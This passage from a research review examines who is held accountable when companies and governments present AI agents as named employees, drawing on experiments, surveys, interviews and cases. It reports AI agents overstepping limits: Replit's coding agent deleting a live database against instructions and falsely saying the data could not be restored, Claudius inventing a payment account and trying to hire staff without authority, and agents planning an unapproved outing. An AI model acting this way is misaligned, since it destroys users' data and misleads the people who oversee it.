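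The 73% is alarming only if one thinks the deployer should answer for all of its AI's fault. One juror thought so, writing that "its creator should bear the burden", but Nguyen and colleagues use this principle as a benchmark without endorsing it. The 27% doesn't depend on the principle, but it counts verdicts that moved toward the victim or user without subtracting those that, like Juror A's, moved toward the deployer. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing anything new about the AI, so some of the changes may have occurred only because people answer slightly differently when asked again.

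Leakage can cost the victim money. If the author lost $100,000 and the court deducts the author's share of the fault, they can recover $90,000 under Juror A's second verdict and $75,000 under Juror C's.

Inside a company, the employee who works with an agent is in roughly the user's position. When a firm concedes that the agent Heath Ledger can't be at fault, people may blame the manager who approved the packet instead of the leaders who chose the system. The juror experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, since none of the jurors was judging a colleague.

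It also casts some doubt on anthropomorphism as the reason people blame AI. At the end, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. Jurors who gave higher ratings for planning and self-control assigned hardly any more fault to the AI in the cases (a correlation of 0.12), and the same was true of those who gave higher ratings for feeling (0.11). Both correlations could be zero, and the margins of error rule out a correlation as high as 0.30.

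The link could still be stronger for the particular AI people are judging, because these ratings concerned other systems. Two-thirds of the jurors also gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings, which left little variation to connect with blame. Nobody compared one group of jurors given an AI with a human name to another group given the same AI without one.

### Why some managers shifted accountability the other way

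Results in this field often conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies of driving. In one, by Awad and colleagues, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made a mistake. In the other, by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more. Nguyen and colleagues point out that whether people blame the automation more or less depends on what the researchers compare.

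That also explains part of the conflict here. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with an AI. In their main comparison, Wiles and colleagues replaced an AI tool with an AI employee, and managers at companies with AI on the organizational chart kept less of the accountability. Both findings can be true if people feel most responsible for work they did with a tool, less when an AI employee did it, and least when another person did it. The averages for all the managers fall in this order, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

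One group in the managers' experiment reviewed documents from a human employee called Alex, which allows a comparison closer to the one in the lending experiments. At companies without AI on the chart, managers kept 3.8 points more of the accountability when the drafter was ALEX-3 than when it was Alex. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the true difference could be zero, but the estimate is in the same direction as the lending results. At companies with AI on the chart, the same analysis implies that managers kept about 6 points less with ALEX-3. The choice of comparison therefore can't explain why the results conflict at companies with AI on the chart, which is where the label seemed to matter.

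The answer format also made a difference. The managers could divide their points among several parties, while participants in the lending experiment used a slider with two ends. Dividing the average points managers gave themselves by the total they gave themselves and the drafter roughly converts their answers to the slider's format.

- With Alex, managers kept 56 points and gave 33 to the team, which was the only place to put Alex's share. If all 33 were meant for Alex, the manager's share is 56/89, or 63%.
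- With ALEX-3, managers kept 58 points and gave 17 to the AI system. The manager's share is 58/75, or 77%, which is 14 points higher than with Alex and looks just like the lending result.
- But ALEX-3 was supposedly on the team as well, and managers gave the team another 19 points. If those were also meant for ALEX-3, the manager's share is 58/94, or 62%, and the difference disappears.

The same answers can look like a strong effect or no effect, depending on what participants meant by "team". Neither extreme is likely to be right, since some of the points given to the team must have been meant for the rest of the team.

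Timing may also matter. Participants in the lending experiments knew that an audit had found a serious mistake, which gave them a reason to ask who could have stopped it. The managers answered before anyone had reported any harm, so they could easily have taken "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" to mean "Whose work is this?" ALEX-3 is a reasonable part of the answer to that second question.

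The managers had also done a task, while the lending participants had only read a story. A manager who has just spent 20 minutes looking for errors knows how hard she tried. Someone who imagines working at Bank X has to rely on general ideas about what people and machines do in banks.

Unlike these differences, autonomy might explain why an organizational chart would matter. The AI in the lending story had no stated powers, so participants could assume that it did as it was told, whereas ALEX-3 supposedly did its work "like your other team members". Managers who already see AI agents on their company's chart may more easily believe that such an agent makes its own decisions, and Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people blame an AI more when it does.

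One result from the managers' experiment counts mildly against this explanation. Wiles and colleagues asked how much authority the company should give an assistant like the one that had drafted the documents. In the tool group, about 43% of managers favored letting it make at least some decisions without a human. The share was about 23 points higher among managers who had read about a human employee, but only 6 points higher among those who had read about ALEX-3, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was no larger at companies with AI on the chart. Managers there may still have thought that ALEX-3 was acting independently, even if they didn't approve of that, but the researchers didn't ask whether they thought so.

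The two findings could both be true of the same manager at different times. She may check a budget less closely because it feels partly like ALEX-3's work, then take all the blame when the company loses money, a position close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Testing this would require following one piece of work from review to failure and questioning both the manager and her director, which none of these experiments did.

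## What surveys and interviews in workplaces report

In surveys and interviews, people describe the AI they actually work with, rather than the invented banks and hackers used in the experiments on blame. These methods can show how often companies give agents a position and what staff think of it, but they can't establish that the position caused what staff describe.

### How many managers have AI on the chart

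The survey that preceded the managers' experiment provides the main figures on how common the practice is. Of the 1,261 managers, directors and executives who answered, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents on an organizational chart or a work chart (a chart of the people and AI systems involved in a process).

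For the second figure, Wiles and colleagues asked managers to answer yes or no to the statement "My company has AI agents listed on our org and/or work charts". A note defined "AI agents" broadly, as software or tools that take on tasks or roles, not people who work on AI. A manager in a finance department could truthfully answer yes if its diagram of invoice processing had a box labeled "automatic matching", even if the software in that box had no name, title or boss. The share of these managers who work with something like Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent, is therefore probably below 23%.

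The two practices overlap only partly. Among managers with agents on a chart, 51% said their leaders present AI as a teammate, compared with 24% of other managers. The approximate shares of the whole sample below combine these percentages and ignore the few managers who may not have answered.

| | Leaders present AI as a teammate or employee | Leaders don't |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents on a chart | 12% | 11% |
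| No AI agents on a chart | 18% | 59% |

Only about one manager in eight reported both. Many companies seem to use the language without putting agents on an organizational chart, and about half of the companies that list agents on a chart don't use the language, at least according to their managers.

The published percentages imply that about 35% of managers at companies with more than 10,000 employees reported agents on an organizational chart, compared with about 15% at the smallest companies. The shares in technology (about 28%) and financial services (about 26%) were somewhat above average. About 30% of ordinary managers reported agents on a chart, compared with about 17% of executives. Executives presumably know the official chart best, so some ordinary managers may have been thinking of their team's own workflow diagram. But the executives may simply have worked at smaller companies.

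### Why 23% of managers is not 23% of companies

Everyone in the survey worked in HR or finance at a private company and had at least two years' experience. About 85% were in the United States, and Krass reports that the rest came from Canada and the European Union. More than half worked at companies with over 1,000 employees, though most companies are far smaller. The survey didn't include government employees or people in other occupations, such as engineers and nurses.

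Counting managers rather than companies also gives more weight to companies that employ many managers. Suppose a survey reaches three managers at one large company that lists AI agents on its organizational chart, and one manager at each of nine small companies that don't. Then 25% of the managers surveyed work at a company that lists agents, but only 10% of the companies list them.

Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, an article from a consulting firm, wrongly reports that 23% of firms now refer to AI agents as "employees". The 23% were managers answering a question about organization charts. Rogelberg makes a smaller error in reporting that nearly a third of managers framed AI as a teammate or employee. Those managers were describing how their leaders present AI, and may not agree.

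Wiles and colleagues know of no earlier systematic evidence on how often companies give AI a formal role, and the other available surveys measure something else. The draft cites two in which 23% and 35% of organizations said they had adopted AI agents. The 23% matches the managers' survey figure for listing agents on charts only by coincidence. If the managers' companies adopted agents at those rates, at least two-thirds of the adopters would have to list them on a chart, which seems implausibly high. More likely, the managers' companies are unusually keen on AI, or some managers counted software that nobody would call an employee, or agents still on trial. According to HCAMag, the consulting firm McKinsey found in 2025 that 62% of organizations were experimenting with agents.

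### Fear, trust and professional identity

The same survey asked managers how they felt about AI. Where leaders presented it as a teammate or employee, managers were keener to adopt it and more optimistic about it, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how the organization would use it. Where leaders presented AI as a tool, managers were also keen to adopt it, without a comparable increase in worry. The survey also asked whether managers agreed that their company's way of talking about AI made them uncertain about their professional identity. Wiles and colleagues plot how agreement varied with the leaders' framing, but the draft's discussion covers only job security and trust.

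These are correlations, so the word "teammate" may not have caused the worry. A company that calls AI a teammate may also be automating more of the work, which would give its staff good reason to fear for their jobs. Oddly, the teammate framing also goes with both more optimism and less trust. One possible reason is that managers reported both by agreeing with statements, including one that said their company's way of talking about AI reduces their trust. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would produce both correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same tendency should have linked the tool framing to worry about jobs.

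Several published accounts nonetheless present these effects as experimental findings. Kropp and colleagues write in a summary of their Harvard Business Review article that a randomized experiment found that humanizing AI can "erode professional identity and trust", and Krass repeats this. Rogelberg reports that participants whose document came from an AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it.

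The experiment in the March draft doesn't support these claims. Its listed outcomes include job insecurity, but not trust or professional identity. In the tool group, 21% reported job insecurity. Telling managers that an AI employee had drafted the documents changed that share by less than 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 6 points. At companies with agents on a chart, the estimated increase was about 4 points, which could easily be chance. The share who wanted to adopt AI tools, 89% in the tool group, fell by less than 2 points, also well within the range of chance. Unless a later version of the study measured trust and identity experimentally, the claims about them must rest on the survey's correlations.

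Managers who had just read that they managed an AI employee were clearly more comfortable with the idea, contrary to what the press accounts would suggest. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the share was 11 percentage points higher among those who had read that they managed one. Only 35% of the tool group were comfortable with having an AI agent on their organizational chart.

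The experiment doesn't rule out a slower effect on morale, because its AI assistant was imaginary, existed for only 20 minutes and threatened nobody's job. A real one added to the org chart the week after a round of layoffs might well threaten jobs. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the org chart is a good way to make people feel easily replaceable.

Self-reports are also a poor guide to oversight. In the survey, 66% of managers at companies that list agents on an organizational chart agreed that they review AI-generated content "more thoroughly", compared with 59% at other companies. When the researchers later gave managers documents supposedly drafted with an AI tool, those at companies with agents on the chart caught 37% of the planted errors, while the others caught 42%. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the first group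 checked more thoroughly.

### Surveys on who should answer for a failure

Surveys find considerable disagreement about responsibility even when they don't ask about names or titles. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents an annual study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's business school and the consultancy GBK Collective. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the October study shows a split on that question, and that managers are unsure whom to hold responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

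Knowledge at Wharton reported that the 2025 edition of the study covered more than 800 senior leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees and at least $50 million in revenue. The 2026 edition is the first to compare leaders with entry-level and mid-level employees. This comparison is useful because leaders decide to deploy an agent, and the people below them usually have to work with it. An executive might think the chain of responsibility is clear while the person approving invoices does not know it exists.

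An Asana survey found a similar lack of agreement. According to Startups Magazine, 20% of workers surveyed would hold the end user accountable when an AI agent fails, and 18% would hold the IT team accountable. If each worker chose one answer, 62% chose neither. Asana has a commercial reason to describe this as a problem, since it sells work management software meant to make clear who is doing what. But *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) also reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

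All of these candidates are people or organizations, so people can be confused about who is responsible without thinking of the software as a colleague. A company with no named agents may have plenty of this confusion. A study that found it at a company with an AI employee would need to compare that company with similar ones that use ordinary software.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The manager who approves Heath Ledger's packets might say "the vendor" when asked for her opinion on fairness ("Who should be responsible?") but "me" when asked to predict what would happen in her office ("Who would get into trouble here?"). Of these answers, only "me" gives her a reason to open the purchase order.

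### Orion and Kevin

Interviewers can ask what people had in mind when they chose "the end user", which a survey count doesn't show. Wiles and colleagues quote a senior executive at a logistics company who described an AI system, which the draft gives the pseudonym Orion. Orion has a job description, a clear role and performance targets, and the executive called it "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

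A survey question about "teammates" would not have picked up that detail, which could matter a good deal. In the experiment, ALEX-3 was the manager's direct report, so she at least had a subordinate to supervise. People don't usually check a peer's work unless asked to, and they can't order a peer to redo it. If Orion sends a shipment to the wrong warehouse, each of its human colleagues could reasonably assume that dealing with Orion is someone else's job. The executive mentioned targets that Orion has to meet but didn't say, in the published remark, who must act if Orion misses them.

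At the organization with the agent called Kevin, people respond to an error with "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Someone who investigates that question may find that a colleague gave Kevin last year's price list, which traces the error to a person and to something the company can fix. Or the staff may decide that Kevin is bad at invoices and look no further. Staff might tick "the AI system" on a survey in either case, so their answers might not show whether they had looked for a human cause.

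But neither remark shows how common these ways of talking are. In the March draft, the researchers don't say how many managers they interviewed or how they chose them, and they use lightly edited quotations as illustrations. A researcher looking for a vivid example will naturally choose the Kevin remark over a manager's comment that the software had a bug. The survey also recorded ordinary answers like that one.

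### Explaining a decision that the software made

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) conducted more systematic interviews for *From Tool to Agent*, spending about an hour and a half with each of 16 workers in the United States. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group the researchers call management. All had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The researchers met them at their workplaces and asked them to demonstrate the system, to see the workarounds as well as hear about them.

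They distinguish authority, which belongs to whoever issues a decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify it or bear its consequences. The three groups show that one party can have the authority while another is accountable.

| Group | What the AI did | Who had authority | What workers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems on scans | The clinician | Check the suggestion and answer for the final decision |
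| Finance | Approved or denied loans | The AI system | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Management | Set schedules or made recommendations that people were expected to follow | Mostly the AI system | Carry out the decision and live with the results |

A radiologist said that humans "make the final call" and that the AI was still "in the background". By contrast, a banker whose system rejects a loan doesn't make the final decision but still faces a customer who wants to know why. The researchers recorded that some workers couldn't explain a system's decision and some tried to change its outcome by trial and error. They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI.

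The banker's position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that nothing has to fail for her to be in it. Even if the loan refusal was correct, she still has to defend a decision that she didn't make and may not understand. In Bovens's terms, she has no explanation to give the forum that demands one.

Telling a manager in the experiment that she is personally accountable for every decision might help, since she had full authority to correct ALEX-3's budgets and the concern was that she would feel too little responsibility for doing so. The same instruction would make the banker's position worse, because she can't act on it.

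The management group is perhaps the most relevant to offices. Lee and colleagues use "manager" to describe the AI's position in the work, not its title. Some of these systems only made recommendations, but people came to be expected to follow them. Someone who is formally allowed to overrule the system may then need a good excuse to do so. Aghion and Tirole would describe this as real authority without formal authority. This evidently happened without anyone putting the software on an organizational chart.

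Each type of work in the study had its own AI role, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The clinicians were physicians with long training and professional standing, while the management group included two crew members at a chain, aged 20 and 23. Physicians might keep more control over any system, whatever its designers intended. The systems were also mostly specialized software for scans, loans and shifts, and the study didn't examine the effect of a persona. It does show that people can lose authority and remain accountable even when the AI has no persona. Lee and colleagues consider 16 interviews enough to describe the three roles but don't claim to have covered every kind of workplace AI.

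### A teammate that doesn't wait for instructions

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) covers something much closer to an AI employee. The researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. These teams had an AI agent, which the paper calls Team Agent, in their group chats, shared documents and code. Over five months, more than 20 teams used it, and it sent over 11,000 responses.

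Team Agent had its own account, so a team could share a file with it as they would with a human colleague. Its developers instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. After reading a chat, it could also act on its own initiative by reporting a software bug, scheduling a meeting that seemed necessary or suggesting that people continue a rambling argument elsewhere.

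When an agent acts without being asked, it is harder to say who used it. If someone types a request, a colleague can ask why they made it and whether they checked the result. But when Team Agent reports a nonexistent bug based on a conversation among eight people, none of them requested the report. Each team had an administrator who set the agent's default access to files, but that person may have been away when it acted. This problem can arise without a persona, although a persona may give the eight people an easy way to describe what happened.

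Qadri and colleagues found that the agent often disrupted a team's work by misreading its unwritten rules. Users had no settled idea of what the agent was or where it stood socially, so each worked this out individually. One member of a team might therefore treat the agent as a junior colleague while another treated it as an annoying notification. A survey that asks each manager how "the company" presents AI would miss that disagreement.

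Users also felt that the agent should earn its autonomy gradually instead of having all of its powers from the start. People usually treat new hires this way, which suggests that thinking of an agent as a colleague can make people more careful, at least at first. This is the "trainee" possibility in research on anthropomorphism. But people apply the same caution to a new car or accounting system, so the wish for a trial period may have little to do with the agent's friendly manner.

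The researchers sought out people who liked the agent and people who disliked it, which helps to reveal a range of reactions but makes it impossible to tell which was typical. Every user had agreed to have the agent on their team, so the study may underrepresent people who objected to the idea. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent. To limit their influence, a separate group of researchers at the company chose the participants and analyzed the interviews, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations.

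As in the managers' experiment, the persona was combined with other features, here the agent's access and initiative, so the interviews can't isolate the effect of the friendly manner. They do suggest that time matters, because a team that watches an agent closely in its first week may stop once team members come to trust it. The introduction to ALEX-3 told managers that it had already been on the team for six months.

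## Cases of companies and governments that gave AI agents names and posts

Reported cases involve real agents in real organizations, sometimes with money or data at stake, but they can't show what effect a name or post had. Journalists pick stories that will interest readers, so they are unlikely to cover a named agent that has reconciled accounts for two years without incident. None of the organizations below also ran the same agent on the same work without the persona or post, so nobody can compare how people behaved with and without it.

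| Deployment | Name or post | What it could do | What went wrong or drew criticism | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 2024 | Employee record, manager, place on the chart | Whatever the customer's own agent could do | Critics said it demeaned human staff | Nobody had to, because Lattice dropped the plan |
| BNY | "Digital employee" with a human manager | Correct payments, draft replies to clients, repair code | Possible effect on jobs | The human manager |
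| ClickUp, 2026 | Stand-in for the chief executive | Answer staff before they may contact him | Staff found the policy jarring | Presumably the chief executive |
| Anthropic's shop | Claudius, shopkeeper, later under an AI chief executive | Choose stock, set prices, deal with customers | Sales at a loss, an invented payment account | Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs |
| HurumoAI | Cofounders and employees | Run a start-up's daily business | Plans for an outing that nobody had approved | Evan Ratliff, the only human |
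| Albania | Diella, "minister" | Help people apply for public services | Its legal status, and corruption charges at the agency that built it | Prime Minister Edi Rama |

### Employee records for software

In July 2024 Lattice, which sells human resources software, announced that its customers would be able to give AI agents official employee records. *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, by its chief executive (Franklin, 2024), promised that these "digital workers" would have training, goals, performance metrics, access to the right systems "and even a manager". A screenshot showed one called Piper on an organizational chart. Franklin also wrote that over half of the HR leaders in Lattice's online community were already planning to hire digital workers, but didn't say how many had replied.

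Lattice dropped the plan three days later. Rogelberg (2024), in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’*, quotes Sawyer Middeleer of the AI sales company Aomni, who wrote that treating agents as employees "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". Lattice had laid off 15% of its staff in January 2023, which probably made the reaction worse. In August 2024, Franklin attributed the reaction to a misunderstanding, according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024).

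Middeleer's complaint was about dignity, not about who would answer for Piper's mistakes, and Piper had no opportunity to make any in Lattice's system. Yet after a failure, an investigator would want a record of which person manages an agent and which systems the agent can reach. Lattice could have offered the same record as a software inventory, probably without protest.

BNY did much of what Lattice abandoned, including giving its digital employees logins and human managers. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that their number grew from 70 to more than 130 in less than a year, and Business Chief's *BNY CEO* gives the number as 140. In Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*, the bank's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, expects that the agents may also be able to contact staff through Microsoft Teams.

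One digital employee handles clients' questions about payments. If a fund manager in Hong Kong asks at 2 a.m. New York time why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent assesses the message's urgency, collects records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Microsoft also reports that payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. Either those 30 seconds include a human review that can't check very much, or the figure leaves out the review, which is the most important step for oversight.

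Public debate about BNY has focused on jobs, and Axios reports that the bank says AI will not affect headcount. Formal responsibility is clear, but no well-known failure has yet shown what happens to the human manager when a digital employee makes a serious mistake. The favorable accounts also warrant some skepticism. Microsoft is one of the bank's suppliers, and Forrester cites the bank's income growth as evidence that the approach is working. That growth has many causes and doesn't measure how carefully managers read what the agents send them.

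### An agent between the staff and the boss

Unlike BNY, where the agent is below a human manager, ClickUp, a software company with 1,300 employees, put an agent above most of its staff. Lazzaro (2026) reports in Fortune that employees who want an answer or a decision from the chief executive, Zeb Evans, must first work through the problem with an AI agent trained to stand in for him. Evans admits that the policy was jarring, but he wanted to force people to get used to turning to agents by default.

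This reverses the usual worry about an AI employee. A manager reviewing the work of ALEX-3, the fictional direct report in the managers' experiment, had full authority to correct it. A ClickUp employee who gets a doubtful answer from the boss's stand-in has to decide whether to overrule an answer that supposedly reflects his views. Suppose it tells her to go ahead with a discount that Evans would have refused. She could fairly say that she used the channel he set up, and he would find it awkward to blame her or the software, since he chose both the agent and the rule. Lazzaro's account doesn't include such a dispute, so we can only guess how ClickUp would settle one.

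### A shopkeeper and its AI manager

The best-documented mistakes come from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, because Anthropic published them. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, had a version of the model Claude run the shop under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs employees filled the fridge.

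Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave a discount to almost anyone who pressed for one, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On April 1 it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, so the human name evidently hadn't confused them about what it was.

Anthropic wrote up the results as a performance review and concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". But it attributed the failures to things people could change, such as the instructions, the business software, and the model's eagerness to please. The danger with asking why "Kevin" made a mistake is that people may not look for a human cause, but talking about an agent as an employee doesn't have to stop them. Anthropic had the advantage of having built the model and knowing how to look inside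 the setup, while a firm that rents its invoice agent from a vendor may have little to examine except the agent's output.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. As chief executive, Cash set sales targets and required Claudius to report back. This would look like added oversight on an organizational chart, and discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved nearly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, turning down more than 100 but granting about eight times as many.

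Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so having Claudius report to Cash didn't provide an independent check. When an employee asked about locking in a price for a large onion purchase in January, both agents were ready to agree, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

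Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When told that it had no authority to employ people, it answered that the matter "would need CEO approval anyway". The CEO was Seymour Cash, also an AI agent. In a chain of command made up of agents, a decision can be passed upward without reaching a person who could be held accountable for it.

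Anthropic seems to have had more success by making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also continued to withhold access to a payment system, so Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Neither measure depends on a persona. However, the company also switched to newer models and added other software during the same phase, so the improvement can't be credited to any single change. The stakes were also low, because most customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom were trying to trick the shop for fun.

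HurumoAI, Ratliff's start-up, is a similar but looser experiment. He told Scientific American that he created the agents first and then founded the company with them. Futurism reports that they rushed to organize a staff outing while he was away, without his permission. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ratliff discussed why agents need stop conditions, which are rules for when the software should quit. A human cofounder who planned an unauthorized trip would be expected to explain it. The agents were Ratliff's equals by title, but only he could have set a rule that ended the planning, so only he could be asked why it happened.

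### Albania's virtual minister

A cabinet post is about the most senior position anyone has given an AI system, apart from a few seats on company boards. Albania's government launched Diella, whose name means "sun", as a chatbot on its public services website in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, shown as a woman in traditional dress. He promised that it would make competitions for government contracts "100% incorruptible".

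Diella has had much less power than its title suggests. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, calls it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarizes a New York Times report from early 2026, describes a system that helps people apply for documents online and is expected to assess bids later. In August 2026 the government still hadn't fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Koha also mentions a German think tank's view that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

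On paper, Albania assigned responsibility more clearly than most companies do. The presidential decree that approved the cabinet makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister" and does not list Diella among the ministers. The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an algorithm can't be accountable to citizens as a minister must be. He also said that Albanian law doesn't define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does.

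An AI agent's title can interfere with accountability even when it doesn't shift blame. When Rama came to parliament to present his program, he gave the floor to Diella, whose video message played on the chamber's screens. Opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The communications professor Artan Fuga argues that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or program. Parliament is what Bovens calls a forum, which can question ministers, and it lost part of its chance to question Rama. But opposition members already disputed the May election, so they might have disrupted the session even without Diella.

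In the later scandal, prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director and deputy director. By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The irony drew press coverage, including ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), which marked the minister's first anniversary.

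A Croatian satirical site published a story about Diella being arrested for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoins. *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) describes how a Russian propaganda network repeated the story as fact, and how the speaker of Russia's lower house then told Vladimir Putin about it as a warning of the dangers of AI. The joke depended on Diella having a name and a post. These may also have made the story easier to believe, but a propaganda network's decision to publish it is poor evidence of what ordinary readers believed.

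Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella, is suing the people and institutions behind the avatar. She says the government used her likeness without permission, and she is seeking €1 million. DW lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama. NDTV's *The Woman Fighting To Reclaim Her Face From Albania's 'AI Minister'* reports that a court refused to suspend the use of her image in the meantime, and that the government calls the lawsuit "nonsense".

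Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That claim can be tested if Diella ever helps decide who wins a contract and a losing bidder demands an explanation. So far, there are no reported tender decisions that Rama or anyone else could blame on Diella.

### One deleted database, several culprits

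The agent in the best-known failure had neither a human name nor a post. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted a live database of business contacts, despite his instructions to leave the code alone. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

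In a post reproduced by SFist (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue". Replit is the name of both the company and the product, so the accusation fits both. According to Tom's Hardware, when he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at his request, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A language model can write a plausible confession of panic like this one whether or not anything comparable happened in the software, because people often explain their mistakes that way.

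Other descriptions also focused on the agent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that the assistant ignored explicit instructions and fabricated data to cover up its error. It also wrongly calls the data loss permanent. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, shifts some attention to users, who may overestimate or misunderstand what coding agents can do.

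Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He thus named the software as the cause but accepted that the company should have prevented the deletion. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

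Those repairs suggest that the deletion happened because an agent doing development work had permission to alter live data. The agent could fail to follow Lemkin's written instruction not to touch the code, but it could not have deleted the data without that permission. An investigation that stopped at "the agent panicked" would have missed the permission problem.

Masad's response also shows that people can say "the agent did it" without shifting accountability away from the company. Nearly everyone described the deletion as something the agent had done, and Replit still apologized, paid and changed its product. It did not suggest that the software should be held responsible, an argument that a Canadian tribunal rejected in a case about Air Canada's chatbot. But Lemkin was a customer who had complained in public, which gave the company good reason to be generous. An employee who approves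 a bad invoice has much less power over how her employer describes the event.

### "User error" and a bombed school

Amazon, by contrast, blamed user error after reports linked an outage to its coding agent, Kiro. A company that makes an agent has a reason to prefer this explanation, because it protects the product's reputation, but the explanation may also be correct. Someone who gives an agent more access than its task requires has made a mistake, and it would be odd to excuse them because software carried out the last step.

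Both kinds of explanation can fit a single failure. Replit could have called the deletion user error because Lemkin had let an experimental agent work near live data. Amazon could have attributed its outage to Kiro. Prevention depends on asking why one person's or one agent's mistake was enough to cause the damage. If people blame only the user, that person is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that other people designed.

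In war, the person nearest the AI system may escape attention altogether. O'Donnell writes that many people blamed Claude for a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran, "when all signs point to a cascade of human errors". He cites this as an example of how people can conveniently blame AI agents for bad human decisions and poor oversight.

O'Donnell mentions the strike only in passing and doesn't identify the errors or who made them, so his remark is weak evidence about what happened. It also can't show that Claude's human first name mattered. People accused Replit's agent of going rogue even though it had no such name. Still, "Claude bombed a school" is a more memorable accusation than one against an unnamed targeting system.

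## What the law says about directors who delegate to AI and companies that blame it

After Replit's agent deleted a customer's data, the company apologized, although it could have blamed the customer. A court can order only a person or an organization to pay, not an AI agent. If Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent, makes an expensive mistake, shareholders might accuse the directors of failing to supervise it, and an unpaid supplier might sue the company. Calling the agent an employee doesn't give the shareholders or the supplier anyone else to sue. It is less clear whether the label could help the directors or the company defend themselves.

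### What a Delaware board can hand over

Delaware's company law matters most in the United States. About 68% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026). Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" let directors delegate daily work, and nothing in the section prevents them from delegating some of it to software. They remain responsible for the result. An opinion published by the Delaware Courts quotes an earlier ruling that "ultimate responsibility" for managing a corporation falls on its board.

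The board can't make the agent a director, because section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, that is, a human being. Section 142, which covers officers such as the treasurer, has no such requirement and lets a company's bylaws or board decide officers' titles and duties. A board could therefore try to appoint Heath Ledger as assistant treasurer, though the section was plainly written for people, since it provides for officers who resign or die.

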